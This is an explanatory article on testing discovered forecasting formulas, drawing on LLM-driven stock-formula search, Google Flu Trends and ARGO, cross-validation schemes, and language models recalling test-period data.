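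The main test used monthly data on American companies, excluding the smallest, with about 400 published characteristics for each company, such as asset growth over the past year or the ratio of book value to market value. The first search used data from 2010 to 2019, and the test covered the 71 months to December 2025. Every 12 months, SEADS searched again on the latest ten years of data, adding the new formulas to its library and keeping written lessons from earlier searches. Every four months, a linear regression refitted the weights on the formulas and the 400 characteristics together. The resulting portfolio bought the top tenth of shares and shorted the bottom tenth.

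A comparison portfolio started with the same library and refitted its weights on the same schedule, but never searched again. The Sharpe ratios were 0.96 with annual searches, 0.71 with the original library and 0.62 with the 400 characteristics alone. Searching again therefore accounted for about three quarters of the gain over the raw characteristics.

The weights behind the 0.71 kept changing, so it is not the score of a completely frozen forecast. The study does not include a matching portfolio with frozen weights, but a separate calculation suggests that one would have done poorly. When Pan and colleagues fitted the weights once on the search period and then kept them fixed, the combined portfolio had a lower Sharpe ratio than the average single formula in 14 of 15 runs.

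### How much the 0.96 can support

Pan and colleagues report annual Sharpe ratios of 0.96 ± 0.04 and 0.71 ± 0.05, but these ranges show only how much the result varied over three runs of the same system on the same 71 months. They leave out the uncertainty from having only 71 months of data, which gives an annual Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 0.4. A table in the paper lists a standard error of about 0.14 for a ratio of 1 because it applies Lo's formula for a monthly ratio to an annual one without converting the result.

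The gap between the two portfolios' ratios can be estimated more precisely than either ratio, because the portfolios hold many of the same shares. If their monthly returns had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.18, and the gap of 0.25 would be 1.4 standard errors. The correlation would have to exceed about 0.95 for the gap to reach two standard errors. This evidence makes the advantage of searching again plausible but does not establish it.

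Even a real gap could come from either newer data or more searching, because the annual searches used newer data but also tried more candidates in total and built a larger library. A portfolio that never searches again could also have done better if the first search had been several times larger. To separate the two effects, a researcher could build the original library from as many candidates as the annual searches tried in total, all tested on data up to 2019.

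Pan and colleagues also reimplemented four rival agent systems and reran their searches every year. *Beyond Prompting* reached 0.91, QuantaAlpha 0.90, and RD-Agent(Q) and AlphaAgent 0.82 each. Most of the differences between systems are within noise. All four rivals did better than SEADS did without new searches, which is some support for searching again in general. The rivals did not carry their libraries and lessons forward as SEADS did, so the results give little reason to think that this feature matters much.

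The returns are before trading costs, which probably favors the annual searches, since new formulas cause extra trades. GPT-5.2's training data may also include evidence of which kinds of formula worked between 2020 and 2025, which no researcher had at the time.

Rerunning a search automatically also repeats its mistakes. Pan and colleagues checked one run of RD-Agent(Q) for formulas that used future data, and their check flagged 18 of the 57 formulas the system had accepted. The check is strict, so some of the flagged formulas may have been harmless, but a search that runs every year without inspection needs a check of this kind in each run.

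### Google Flu Trends

The best-known case outside finance is Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008. It estimated the percentage of American doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness (a fever with a cough or sore throat). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, publishes this figure after a delay of one to two weeks, while Google's estimates were available within about a day.

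Google's engineers started with weekly counts of the 50 million most common search queries in the United States. For each query in each of nine regions, they fitted a model with that query as its only predictor, 450 million models in total. They ranked the queries by how closely these models tracked official figures for weeks left out of the fit, and found that adding together the top 45 gave the best estimates. The final formula was

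ln(I / (1 − I)) = α ln(Q / (1 − Q)) + error

Here I is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that use one of the 45 queries, and α is a single coefficient for all regions. The engineers fitted the formula to data from September 2003 to March 2007, and its estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the official figures. They then tested it on 42 later weeks that they had not used in the search or the fit. The average correlation was 0.97, and the lowest in any region was 0.92.

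Chance alone cannot explain a fit like that. If the 128 weekly figures for each region were independent, the best of 50 million unrelated random series would be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.46 with them. But the weeks were not independent. They came from four winters, and the holdout contained one more, all with ordinary seasonal flu. Any query that people make mainly in winter would track such data. "High school basketball" was among the top 100 queries, though it was not among the final 45.

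Researchers at Google and the CDC measured how the formula did during the H1N1 influenza pandemic, which began in the spring of 2009 (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*). From the end of March to the start of August, its correlation with the official figures fell to 0.29. Over the whole pandemic period, it underestimated the share of doctor visits by an average of 1.4 percentage points. Almost half of the search volume in the formula came from queries about complications of flu, such as pneumonia and bronchitis, and people made fewer of these searches in 2009 than earlier flu levels would have predicted. A holdout from 2007 and 2008 could not have shown that the relation between searches and illness would change.

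Google selected the queries again, with the first months of the pandemic added to the data, and launched a new formula in September 2009. The new formula had about 160 queries, while the old one had about 40 by Cook and colleagues' count. Only 11 queries were in both. The word "flu" appeared in 72% of the new formula's queries and 14% of the old one's.

The new formula's correlation for the first wave was 0.95, but that wave was in its training data. The second wave, from August to December, is a better test, although its first six weeks were also in the training data. For the second wave, the new formula's correlation was 0.985, against 0.916 for the old formula, and its typical error was 0.7 percentage points instead of 2.3. Searching again improved the predictions, at least for the next few months, and the improvement cannot simply reflect an easier period because Cook and colleagues ran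 both formulas side by side.

Google expected to update the Flu Trends formula every year, but the next revision came in August 2013 (Kandula and Shaman, 2019, *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*). By then the formula had gone from underestimating flu to overestimating it. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *The Parable of Google Flu* that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In the 2012–13 season, it predicted more than double the official share of doctor visits for flu-like illness.

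A simple forecast from older official figures and the usual seasonal pattern had an average absolute error of 0.31, compared with 0.49 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the search data still contained useful information even while the formula was failing.

Press coverage of the severe 2012–13 flu season may have caused some extra searches, but Lazer and colleagues note that it cannot explain two years of overestimates. They suspect changes to Google's search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could have increased flu searches by people without flu. The evidence is circumstantial because Google never published the full list of queries in its formula.

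### Weekly refitting in ARGO

Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, designed a method to avoid these failures. ARGO estimates the current week's flu level from the official figures for the previous 52 weeks and the current volume of 100 search terms:

y(t) = μ + α₁ y(t − 1) + … + α₅₂ y(t − 52) + β₁ X₁(t) + … + β₁₀₀ X₁₀₀(t) + error

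Here y is the official share of doctor visits, transformed as in Google's formula, and each X is the logarithm of one term's search volume. Every week, ARGO refits all 153 coefficients on the latest 104 weeks of data. Because there are more coefficients than observations, the fit includes a penalty that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. On average, 14 of the 100 search terms had a nonzero coefficient each week.

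ARGO falls between refitting a formula and searching for it again. Yang and colleagues chose its 100 terms twice, using data up to March 2009 and then up to May 2010, and kept the second list for five years. Each weekly fit could drop terms on the list or bring them back. The first list included "march vacation" and "basketball standings", but the fit often gave such terms a coefficient of zero.

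The table shows typical errors (root mean squared error) relative to a forecast that repeats last week's official figure. A value below 1 means a smaller error than that forecast's. All the methods except Google Flu Trends itself refitted their coefficients on a rolling two-year window.

| Method | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2011–12 season | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 3.02 | 4.45 |
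| Search terms alone, refitted | 0.92 | 2.03 | 1.09 |
| Last three official figures alone | 0.96 | 1.05 | 1.19 |
| Google Flu Trends plus last three official figures | 0.91 | 1.38 | 1.28 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

Refitting the coefficients on search terms cut the error by more than half compared with Google Flu Trends and avoided the worst errors of 2012–13. But the refitted formula was only slightly better than repeating last week's figure, and by average absolute error it was 5% worse. Using official figures alone was also only slightly better than repeating last week's. ARGO, which used both searches and recent official figures, had an error about a third lower than either method. Most of its gain over Google Flu Trends therefore came with refitting, but the formula became clearly useful only when the fit combined the two sources.

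These comparisons leave some doubt about how much the searches add. ARGO uses 52 past weeks of official figures, while the benchmark without searches uses only three. *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States*, which applies the method to individual states from 2012 to 2017, uses a fairer benchmark with all 52 weeks. ARGO still did better, but that version also uses electronic health records, so the searches may not account for all of the improvement.

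ARGO also made mistakes when conditions changed suddenly. It underestimated flu at the start of the 2009 pandemic, then gave more weight to searches and less to past official figures the following week. A surge in searches at the height of the 2012–13 season led it to miss the peak by one week. The refitted model with search terms alone missed the peak by two weeks, and Google Flu Trends missed it by about four.

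The CDC revises its figures for weeks after first publishing them, so Yang and colleagues repeated their test with the figures available in each week. ARGO still had the lowest error of the methods over the whole period. Each weekly estimate uses only past data, but ARGO's design relied on hindsight, which is harder to remove. Yang and colleagues chose a two-year window and recent official figures to remedy the failures of 2009 and 2012–13, which were already well known, and then tested ARGO on the same years.

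### What later studies found

Kandula and Shaman argue that earlier studies judged Google Flu Trends too harshly by comparing it with final official figures. The first official figures also contain errors. Outside the 2012–13 season, the mean squared error of Google Flu Trends was 2.5 times that of the first official figures, and in 2012–13 it was 33 times as large.

They then trained a second model to correct Google's original estimates, using the previous three weeks of estimates and official figures. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the first official figures. So updating the correction with each new official report could have prevented the worst of the failure without a new search for queries.

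By contrast, Google revised the Flu Trends formula again in August 2014, but Kandula and Shaman found that the new version was not a marked improvement over earlier ones in 2014–15. Google ended the service in August 2015.

*Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* also supports constant updating. A model refitted as new data arrived had a lower average absolute error with Google's estimates than with past flu levels alone. The reduction ranged from 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on the length of the training window, so the direction of the benefit was consistent but its size is uncertain.

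### Chasing noise and hiding failures

An objection to frequent retraining is that new weights may follow noise instead of real changes. Suppose a pool has K independent formulas with equal volatility, and the researcher weights each one in proportion to its average return over the last T years. If the best possible weights would give an annual Sharpe ratio of S, the refitted weights give about

S² / √(S² + K/T)

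K/T measures the noise in the estimated averages. Suppose the pool has ten equally good formulas, the best possible ratio is 1.5, and the researcher refits on five years of data. K/T is then 10/5 = 2, and the refitted weights reach a ratio of about 2.25 / √(2.25 + 2) = 1.09. Fixed equal weights would reach 1.5.

If five of the ten formulas stop working and five years pass, so that the window contains only new data, equal weights give a ratio of 0.75 and refitted weights about 0.64. Refitting still does worse because noise in the estimated weights lowers the ratio more than keeping the five useless formulas does. If the five formulas instead reverse, so that shares with high scores do worse than the rest, equal weights give a ratio of zero and refitted weights 1.09. Refitting helps when the change is large, and Google Flu Trends in 2012–13 was an extreme example of such a change.

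Fitting the weights to noise worsens a formula's walk-forward results, because each set of weights is tested on later data. A researcher can measure the damage by running a copy with frozen weights alongside the refitted one, as Cook and colleagues did with the two flu formulas. If the frozen copy does better, retraining is making the predictions worse.

A stronger objection is that retraining can hide a formula's failure. If a formula in a pool stops working, refitting reduces its weight towards zero, and the pool's record may hardly change. If the formula's predictions start to point in the wrong direction, refitting gives it a negative weight, and the record stays good even though the idea behind the formula has turned out to be wrong. Google Flu Trends might have looked sound throughout 2012–13 if a correction like Kandula and Shaman's had been in place from the start.

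Whether it matters that refitting can hide a formula's failure depends on what the researcher is claiming. A health official who wants an accurate flu estimate this week is better off with the refitted formula. A researcher who claims that certain searches consistently track flu needs to know that they stopped doing so. An investor who bought a formula because of the economic idea behind it also needs to know if it stopped working. The frozen copy shows this failure, as does a log of the refitted weights, especially if some of them change sign.

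The decision to retrain can hide failures as well. Google revised its formula after the missed wave of 2009 and again after the overestimates of 2012–13. Nobody can backtest a rule like "search again after an embarrassing failure" without first defining what counts as one. Results also tend to improve after an unusually bad spell even without a revision, so a better season after a revision is weak evidence that the revision helped. A fixed schedule, such as the annual searches in SEADS, avoids both problems.

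Searching again on the most recent data may not be the best choice either. Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues (*Learning from pandemics*, 2026) grouped 42 flu-related search terms by how their volumes moved during the 2009 pandemic, when fear and press coverage led many people who were not ill to search. They then trained models on the ordinary flu seasons that followed and tested them on later seasons, using six different split dates. Models that used only a well-chosen group of terms were more accurate and more stable than models that used every term. An unusual period from years ago can therefore be more useful for choosing terms than several similar recent years, because it separates predictors that normally move together.

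Retraining doesn't help when the outcome itself changes meaning. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people changed when and why they saw a doctor, and COVID-19 causes many of the same symptoms as flu. In response, the CDC changed the target of its forecasting challenge in 2021–22 from doctor visits for flu-like illness to weekly hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed flu, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*.

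## Walk-forward testing compared with other validation schemes

A walk-forward test runs through history once, in chronological order, and its result can depend heavily on that order. Suppose a formula earns 10% in each of two years and loses 10% in each of two others, and a trader bets each year that it will repeat the previous year's result. If the two good years come first, the trader gains 10% in the second year, loses 10% in the third, and gains 10% in the fourth by betting against the formula. If good and bad years alternate, the trader loses 10% in each of the last three years.

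The order of events is useful because it shows how long good spells tend to last. But one history contains few spells, so a good walk-forward score may depend heavily on the particular sequence. Comparisons between methods are uncertain for the same reason. The worked example *NCO*, from the portfolio-building library skfolio, reports a Sharpe ratio of 1.30 for one method and 0.88 for its benchmark on a single historical path, but cautions that one path may not be enough to compare the two.

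Early folds also have little training data. With an expanding window, the 2010–2025 schedule has six years of data before the first test year and 15 before the last, an average of 10.5. An investor who fits the formula in 2026 will have 16. Li (2026) argues in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* that walk-forward scores are therefore too pessimistic, and that they favor simple models because complex ones gain more from extra data. The schedule also never tests the formula on 2010 to 2015.

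### Blocked and purged k-fold

K-fold cross-validation avoids both problems by testing every part of the record. Suppose a researcher has data from 2014 to 2025 and cuts them into six two-year blocks. The researcher leaves out one block, fits on the other five, scores the forecast on the missing block, and repeats this for each block. All twelve years then have a test score, and every fit has used ten years of data. The score for 2018 and 2019, for example, comes from a model trained on 2014 to 2017 and 2020 to 2025.

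Many programs shuffle the dates before dividing them, which is dangerous with time series. Li demonstrates this with 3,000 periods of random returns. The model used four moving averages of past returns to predict the total return over the next 20 periods. For each test date, it found the training date with the most similar moving averages and copied that date's outcome. True predictability was zero, but shuffled five-fold testing gave an IC of 0.32, more than ten times that of a good real formula. This happened because almost every test date was next to a training date with nearly the same moving averages and an outcome that included 19 of the same 20 returns.

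Keeping each fold as one continuous block cut the IC to 0.004, because only dates near the edges of a block then had close neighbors in the training data. Walk-forward testing gave an IC of 0.017 (standard error 0.015), and a holdout of the last 20% gave 0.044 (standard error 0.028). Li chose a model that benefits unusually strongly from leakage, so the effect would be smaller for a linear formula.

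Purged k-fold purges training data on both sides of the test block and adds an embargo after it. With 20-day outcomes, the researcher drops about 20 dates on each side of 2018–2019 and perhaps another 50 afterwards, which is less than 4% of the ten years of training data.

Purging is not enough to validate a discovered formula. If a program searches the whole record and the researcher then uses k-fold only to fit weights, the search has already used every test block to choose the formulas. A valid test has to repeat the search in each fold. With six folds and a search as large as Jin and colleagues', that takes 240,000 evaluations.

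### Combinatorial purged cross-validation

Combinatorial purged cross-validation (CPCV) leaves out several blocks at a time, so that each period gets several test scores from models with different training data. With six groups and two left out, there are 15 possible pairs, and therefore 15 splits. The procedure is:

1. Cut the record into six groups in date order.
2. Choose two groups as test data and fit on the other four, after purging and applying an embargo around each test group.
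3. Store the forecasts for both test groups.
4. Repeat for all 15 pairs.
5. Join the stored forecasts into complete paths, each covering all six groups once.

The 15 splits produce 30 sets of forecasts, five for each group, which is enough for five paths. With N groups and k left out of each split, the number of paths is k/N times the number of splits. The table shows one way to build the paths. Each entry is the other group left out of the training data for that forecast.

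| Path | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Group 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The researcher can then compute five Sharpe ratios instead of one and see how much the result depends on the training data.

However, the five paths are not independent, because they all use the same returns from the same twelve years. If a formula is fixed, with no weights to refit, all five paths are identical and their Sharpe ratios have no spread. Yet with only twelve years of data, an annual Sharpe ratio still has a standard error of about 0.29. A narrow spread across paths therefore shows that refitting is stable, but is no evidence that the formula will keep working.

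Of the 30 sets of forecasts, 24 also come from models trained on some data from after the period being forecast. Only the five sets for group 6, and the set for group 5 when groups 5 and 6 are both left out of training, come from models trained entirely on earlier data.

### Repeated holdouts

A repeated holdout varies the test period without training on data that comes after it. The researcher picks a date at random, fits on a fixed length of data before it, tests on a shorter stretch after it, and then repeats the process with another date. In the version that Cerqueira and colleagues tested, each of the ten rounds used 60% of the record for training and the next 10% for testing.

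The random test periods can overlap, unlike the steps of a walk-forward test. In that version, they all fall within the last 40% of the record, which has room for only four separate test periods. Ten scores therefore provide no more evidence than four separate periods would, and they cannot show how the method would have done in the first 60%. Palomar's *Backtesting Portfolios* also covers multiple randomized backtests, which vary the shares as well as the dates.

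### Training data, coverage and time order

Li proves that no scheme can combine large training sets, tests on the whole record and strict time order. For a scheme that respects time order, let p be the share of the record before the earliest test date. The fold that tests this date can train on at most p, and because no test period starts earlier, the test periods together cover at most 1 − p. So if α is the smallest training share in any fold and β is the share of the record that gets tested, α + β cannot exceed 1.

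For schemes that also train on later data, the general rule is

α + β ≤ 1 + Λ

where Λ is the largest share of the record that any fold uses as training data from after its first test date. The table applies this to several schemes, ignoring purging and counting validation data as training data.

| Scheme | Smallest training share (α) | Share tested (β) | Later data used (Λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout, last 3 of 16 years | 81% | 19% | 0 |
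| Expanding walk-forward, last 10 of 16 years | 38% | 62% | 0 |
| Repeated holdout, 60% training and 10% test | 60% | up to 40% | 0 |
| Six-fold cross-validation | 83% | 100% | 83% |
| CPCV, six groups with two left out | 67% | 100% | 67% |

A single holdout and an expanding walk-forward test both reach the limit of 1 and differ only in how they divide the record. A holdout of the last ten years would have the same α and β as the walk-forward test, but the walk-forward test uses more training data on average because it retrains as its window expands.

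A scheme that trains on later data cannot keep those data far from the test period. Li shows that if every fold trains on at least a fraction α of the record, some training date must fall after a test date by no more than a fraction 1 − α of the record's length. With six folds over twelve years, that gap is at most two years. A longer embargo would leave less data for training.

A leak does less harm when the test and training dates are further apart. Li proves that the resulting error in the expected score is at most 2M × b(δ), where M is the largest possible loss on one forecast, δ is the gap between a test date and the next training date, and b(δ) measures how strongly data up to one date depend on data at least δ later. If dependence fades quickly, a moderate gap makes the bound small. Li suggests a gap equal to the outcome horizon plus two or three times the period over which dependence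 fades. For 20-day outcomes and dependence that fades over about 20 days, the gap would be 60 to 80 days.

### What the bounds leave out

The inequality and the bound on leakage hold even if the market changes. Li's calculation of how much short training sets worsen forecasts assumes that the market stays the same (stationarity) and that more data never make a forecast worse. In a changing market, old data can make a forecast worse, as in the earlier example of a mean return that shifted 36 months ago. A rolling window then has an advantage that Li's calculation does not include.

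The leakage bound has a different limitation, which Li acknowledges. It measures dependence between past and future data, but a market can change without any such dependence. Suppose a formula's daily returns are independent, and their mean drops to zero at the start of 2020. The bound is zero for any gap, yet a model trained on 2022 to 2025 already reflects the drop when it forecasts 2020 and 2021.

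Suppose the formula earned 0.7% a month from 2014 to 2019 and nothing afterwards, and the researcher weights it by its average return. In January 2020, an investor would have seen six years of returns averaging 0.7% a month. Six-fold cross-validation would leave out 2020 and 2021 but train on the four later years of zero returns, which would lower the average to 0.42%. It would therefore give the failing formula 40% less weight than an investor with only past data would have. If the formula had lost 0.7% a month after 2019, cross-validation would cut the weight by 80%.

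Qu and colleagues found that value, quality and growth formulas lost their edge in the CSI 500 after 2020, which suggests that regime breaks happen. An embargo of a few months after the test block would not help, because the new regime lasted for years.

The same objection applies when investors respond to earlier discoveries. Once many funds trade on a formula, their trades change later prices, and a search on those prices may find a second formula that profits from the funds' behavior. If the second formula is tested on years before the funds adopted the first, it could look useless even though it works now, or look good for reasons that no longer apply. Either way, no investor ever faced the combination of formula and market being tested.

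Li concludes that a gap between training and test data can fix the part of the problem caused by ordinary dependence, but only testing in time order can deal with a changing market. The objection to training on later data is much weaker if old regimes return regularly, because later data then resemble the data an investor will have.

### Comparisons on simulated and real series

Cerqueira and colleagues compared 11 validation methods by how closely each predicted a model's real error on later data. For each series, they applied the methods to the first 70% of the record, then fitted the model on all of that data and measured its error on the last 30%. The main model combined simple rules with regressions, and the conclusions were similar for two other types of model.

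On simulated series of 200 values whose behavior never changed, cross-validation generally did better than a single holdout. None of the other methods was consistently best. Walk-forward testing in blocks did best on one of the three types of series and worst on another, with each type simulated 1,000 times.

The results changed with 62 real series, including water use, air quality, river flows and share prices. Repeated holdouts had the best average rank, followed closely by the single holdout. Cross-validation tended to make the models look better than they were, while the methods that kept time order tended to make them look worse. Cerqueira and colleagues then used a statistical test for changes in behavior to split the series into 31 stationary and 31 non-stationary ones. On the stationary series, standard shuffled cross-validation had the best average rank, followed by repeated holdouts.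 On the non-stationary series, shuffled cross-validation was among the worst, and the two holdout methods were the best.

These results support validating in time order, but not walk-forward testing in particular. The design also favors holdouts somewhat, because the true error was measured at the end of each series, and a holdout tests on the data closest to that point.

In *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, Schnaubelt (2019) controlled the type of change by simulating the data. Each of the 1,000 simulations produced 10,000 observations, with each value depending on up to five earlier ones. The validation schemes used the first 80%, and the last 20% gave the true error. The table shows results for linear regression for different coefficient patterns. Each figure is 100 times the mean squared difference between the estimated and true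 error, where error is the share of variance the model failed to explain.

| How the coefficients changed | Shuffled 10-fold | Blocked 10-fold | Expanding walk-forward | Holdout, last 30% | Holdout, last 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.087 |
| Steady fall of 10% | 0.190 | 0.167 | 0.094 | 0.088 | 0.119 |
| Random jumps | 1.792 | 1.620 | 1.257 | 0.977 | 0.727 |
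| Regular cycle | 0.277 | 0.265 | 0.301 | 0.428 | 0.487 |

Cross-validation was most accurate when conditions stayed the same or returned in a cycle. When the coefficients drifted or jumped permanently, a holdout was most accurate, followed by walk-forward testing. When Schnaubelt varied the speed of a steady decline, cross-validation and walk-forward methods were similarly accurate up to a total fall of about 6%. Walk-forward methods were best for moderate declines, and validating on the last 10% of the data was best once the fall exceeded about 18%. Even with a 10% fall, cross-validation was better for records shorter than about 2,000 observations.

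Schnaubelt explains the pattern with an approximation for a model that predicts each value from the one before it. Leaving out a small correction, the share of variance the model explains is about

φ(test)² − (φ(test) − φ(train))² − (1 − φ(train)²) / n

Here φ is the coefficient during the test or training period, and n is the number of training observations. The first term is the best possible score, the second is the loss from training on a different relation, and the third is the loss from estimating the coefficient on limited data. In real use, the training data always come before the forecasts, so a drifting coefficient causes the second loss. Walk-forward folds reproduce that loss, while cross-validation folds often train on both sides of the test block and miss some of it. But walk-forward folds have a smaller n, which makes the third term larger.

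Schnaubelt also tested the schemes on companies in the S&P 500 from 1990 to 2015. Each of 1,000 rounds drew about five years of daily data and 250 shares at random, and the models predicted which shares would beat that day's median return. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, shuffled cross-validation typically misjudged the true accuracy by 1.04 percentage points. The typical error was 0.68 points for blocked cross-validation and 0.59 for an expanding walk-forward test. The scheme with the smallest error, 0.53 points, also moved forward in time but tested each model on all the remaining data, so recent dates counted several times.

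These gaps matter because accuracy in such tasks is typically about 54%, only four points better than guessing. Shuffled cross-validation overstated accuracy by 0.89 points on average, more than a fifth of that advantage. The case against blocked cross-validation is weaker, because it overstated accuracy by 0.41 points, compared with 0.27 for the expanding walk-forward test. Removing five observations on each side of a block made almost no difference, probably because the models predicted one day at a time and their outcomes did not overlap.

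### Why the studies disagree

Arian, Norouzi Mobarekeh and Seco (2024), in *Backtest Overfitting in the Machine Learning Era*, reached the opposite conclusion by simulating markets with changing volatility, sudden price jumps and regime switches. They compared walk-forward testing, ordinary and purged k-fold, and combinatorial purged cross-validation (CPCV) by the probability of backtest overfitting and the deflated Sharpe ratio. CPCV did best on both measures, and walk-forward testing was notably worse at preventing false discoveries.

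The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Cerqueira and colleagues and Schnaubelt measured how close each scheme's score came to a model's later error, while Arian and colleagues tested whether the scheme led to an overfitted choice among strategies. A scheme that overstates every strategy's Sharpe ratio by 0.5 would do badly on the first test, but it could do well on the second because it still ranks the strategies correctly. Schnaubelt notes that low variance usually matters more for choosing a model, while low bias matters more for predicting its performance. CPCV uses the whole record for testing, which should help keep the variance low.

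A simulated market that switches among a fixed set of regimes will return to old ones, so data from after the test period are a fair substitute for data from before it. Cross-validation also performed best in Schnaubelt's simulations when conditions followed a cycle. A simulation of this kind usually has no investors who discover a formula and trade away its profits, so it can't show the harm of training on the years after the discovery.

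The measure of success, the probability of backtest overfitting, may also have favored CPCV, because it comes from a method that rearranges blocks of time and largely ignores their order, as CPCV does. A scheme that does well on this measure makes choices that hold up across rearranged pieces of the same history, but those choices can still fail in later years. Gençay's search had a probability of 0.01 and failed its holdout.

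One procedure can use both kinds of scheme. Li recommends choosing settings with purged k-fold inside the training data, then testing on a later period that was not used for any choice. Cross-validation then uses no data from after the date when an investor would have chosen the settings. In a walk-forward test, the researcher can repeat this procedure at each retraining date.

### Testing on all the data

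All these schemes divide the data, and some econometricians argue that researchers often should not. Inoue and Kilian (2005) argue in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* that a holdout test has less data and therefore less power, so it will often miss a real relation. This could explain the common pattern in which a predictor passes a test on the full record but fails on held-out data, though many researchers conclude from it that the full-sample result was a product of searching. Inoue and Kilian add that a researcher can search for a good holdout result too, and that corrected thresholds can allow for a search in either kind of test.

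Diebold concluded from Hansen and Timmermann's results that testing on all the data is usually better. He still finds tests on later data useful because they show how a forecast performed during particular historical episodes, which a single full-sample statistic does not.

The argument about power is stronger than it may seem, even after a large search. Suppose we have twelve years of data and N independent formulas, one with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and the rest worthless. One researcher tests every formula on all twelve years and divides the usual 5% error rate by N to account for the search. Another picks the formula that performs best in the first eight years and tests it on the last four at the 5% level. The table gives each researcher's chance of finding and confirming the real formula with one-sided tests.

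| Formulas tried | Full record, corrected for the search | Eight years for search, four for testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 64% |
| 100 | 57% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 22% |
| 40,000 | 11% | 6% |

The full-sample test does better in every row. The holdout loses power twice, because the search has only eight years of data to find the real formula and the test has only four to confirm it.

This advantage depends on knowing N. If the researcher corrects for 100 formulas when there were 1,000, all worthless, the chance of at least one false success is 39% instead of 5%, and if there were 10,000, it is over 99%. The single test on the last four years keeps its 5% error rate in both cases. Correcting for too many formulas doesn't raise the error rate, but it makes a real formula harder to confirm. If the true number is 1,000 and the researcher allows for 40,000, the chance of confirming the real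 formula drops from 33% to 11%.

A program can log every formula it evaluates, as Gençay's did, but the log may not include earlier versions of the program or ideas that researchers took from papers on the same data. Even with a complete log, correcting for the number of trials is not enough when earlier results guide later attempts. Suppose a program tests 100 independent worthless formulas of equal volatility, reverses the ones that lost money, and then combines all 100 in equal amounts. The combination is the 101st trial, but its t-statistic on the same data will average about 8, because the 100 t-statistics average about 0.8 after the reversals and add up to 80, while the noise in their sum is √100, or 10. A correction for 101 trials sets the threshold at 3.3, so the worthless combination would usually pass. Programs that build pools of formulas and refit their weights can produce the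 same kind of result.

A safer correction would count every formula the search could have built, not only the ones it tried. The AlphaPADI vocabulary allows about 5 × 10^35 strings of 20 symbols. Dividing the 5% error rate by that number gives a threshold of about 12.8, which would require a Sharpe ratio of 3.7 over twelve years. Most of those strings are not valid formulas, but even if only one in a million were valid, the threshold would be about 11.7. This correction would not account for the choice of weights either.

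The case for full-sample tests therefore applies to a fixed list of candidates, if every candidate is counted, as well as to a single formula specified in advance. A holdout test has less power, but it gives candidates from a guided search a threshold that does not depend on the search.

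## Test data that a language model has already seen

A language model that proposes formulas has already trained on a large part of the internet, which may include news, market commentary and research papers about the test years. Even if the researcher withholds prices from a 2023 to 2025 holdout, the model may have learned which shares soared, which shocks occurred and which kinds of formula stopped working. A genetic program does not have this problem because it starts with no market knowledge and uses only the data it receives. For a language model, only outcomes after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends, are certain to be new.

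Walk-forward testing has the same problem. If a language model with training text up to the end of 2025 proposes the formulas in every fold of the yearly schedule for 2010 to 2025, it has already seen text about all ten test years. This tends to raise every fold's score, so averaging the folds makes the result look more precise without making it more accurate.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, suggest judging whether a task is at risk by asking whether an analyst's answer would change if they knew what happened later. That knowledge would change which formula an analyst chooses to try, but not the code they write for a formula that someone else has specified.

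### Remembered prices and remembered lessons

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training text ends in October 2023, for the closing level of the S&P 500 on thousands of past days. Its average error was 0.61% for days before the cutoff and 16.87% for later days.

Recall is harder to spot when the prompt includes recent prices. With the previous two closing levels in the prompt, the average error was low both before the cutoff (0.50%) and after it (0.64%), because yesterday's level is a good guess for today's. The difference was clearer in the direction of the daily move, which GPT-4o got right 81% of the time before the cutoff and 54% after it.

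Telling the model to ignore later information did not help. GPT-4o was told to use nothing after 2010 and asked whether American economic growth had exceeded 2.5% in each quarter. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of later ones. Removing names and dates also failed in many cases. GPT-4o identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time from anonymized transcripts of calls with investors.

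Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that a model's forecasts for years before its training cutoff cannot show how well it forecasts. A correct forecast could come from skill or recall, and a wrong one could be a real forecasting error or an imitation of someone who did not know the outcome.

A formula has little room to encode prices that a language model remembers, because the same 20 symbols score every share on every day and cannot store each share's return on each date. A program that trades directly can use remembered prices, for example by buying a particular share just before it rises.

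General knowledge of what worked is a bigger risk for formula search because it is so compact. Suppose there are 20 families of formula, all worthless and independent, and a language model's training text reveals which one did best in the test years. If the model proposes that family, the score is inflated as much as if a researcher had tested 20 finalists on the holdout and reported the best, but the log records only one test.

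A model's knowledge of the test period could be ordinary. For example, a model trained on a later paper about the decline of value, quality and growth formulas in the CSI 500 might avoid those types of formulas in a search meant to use only what was known in 2019.

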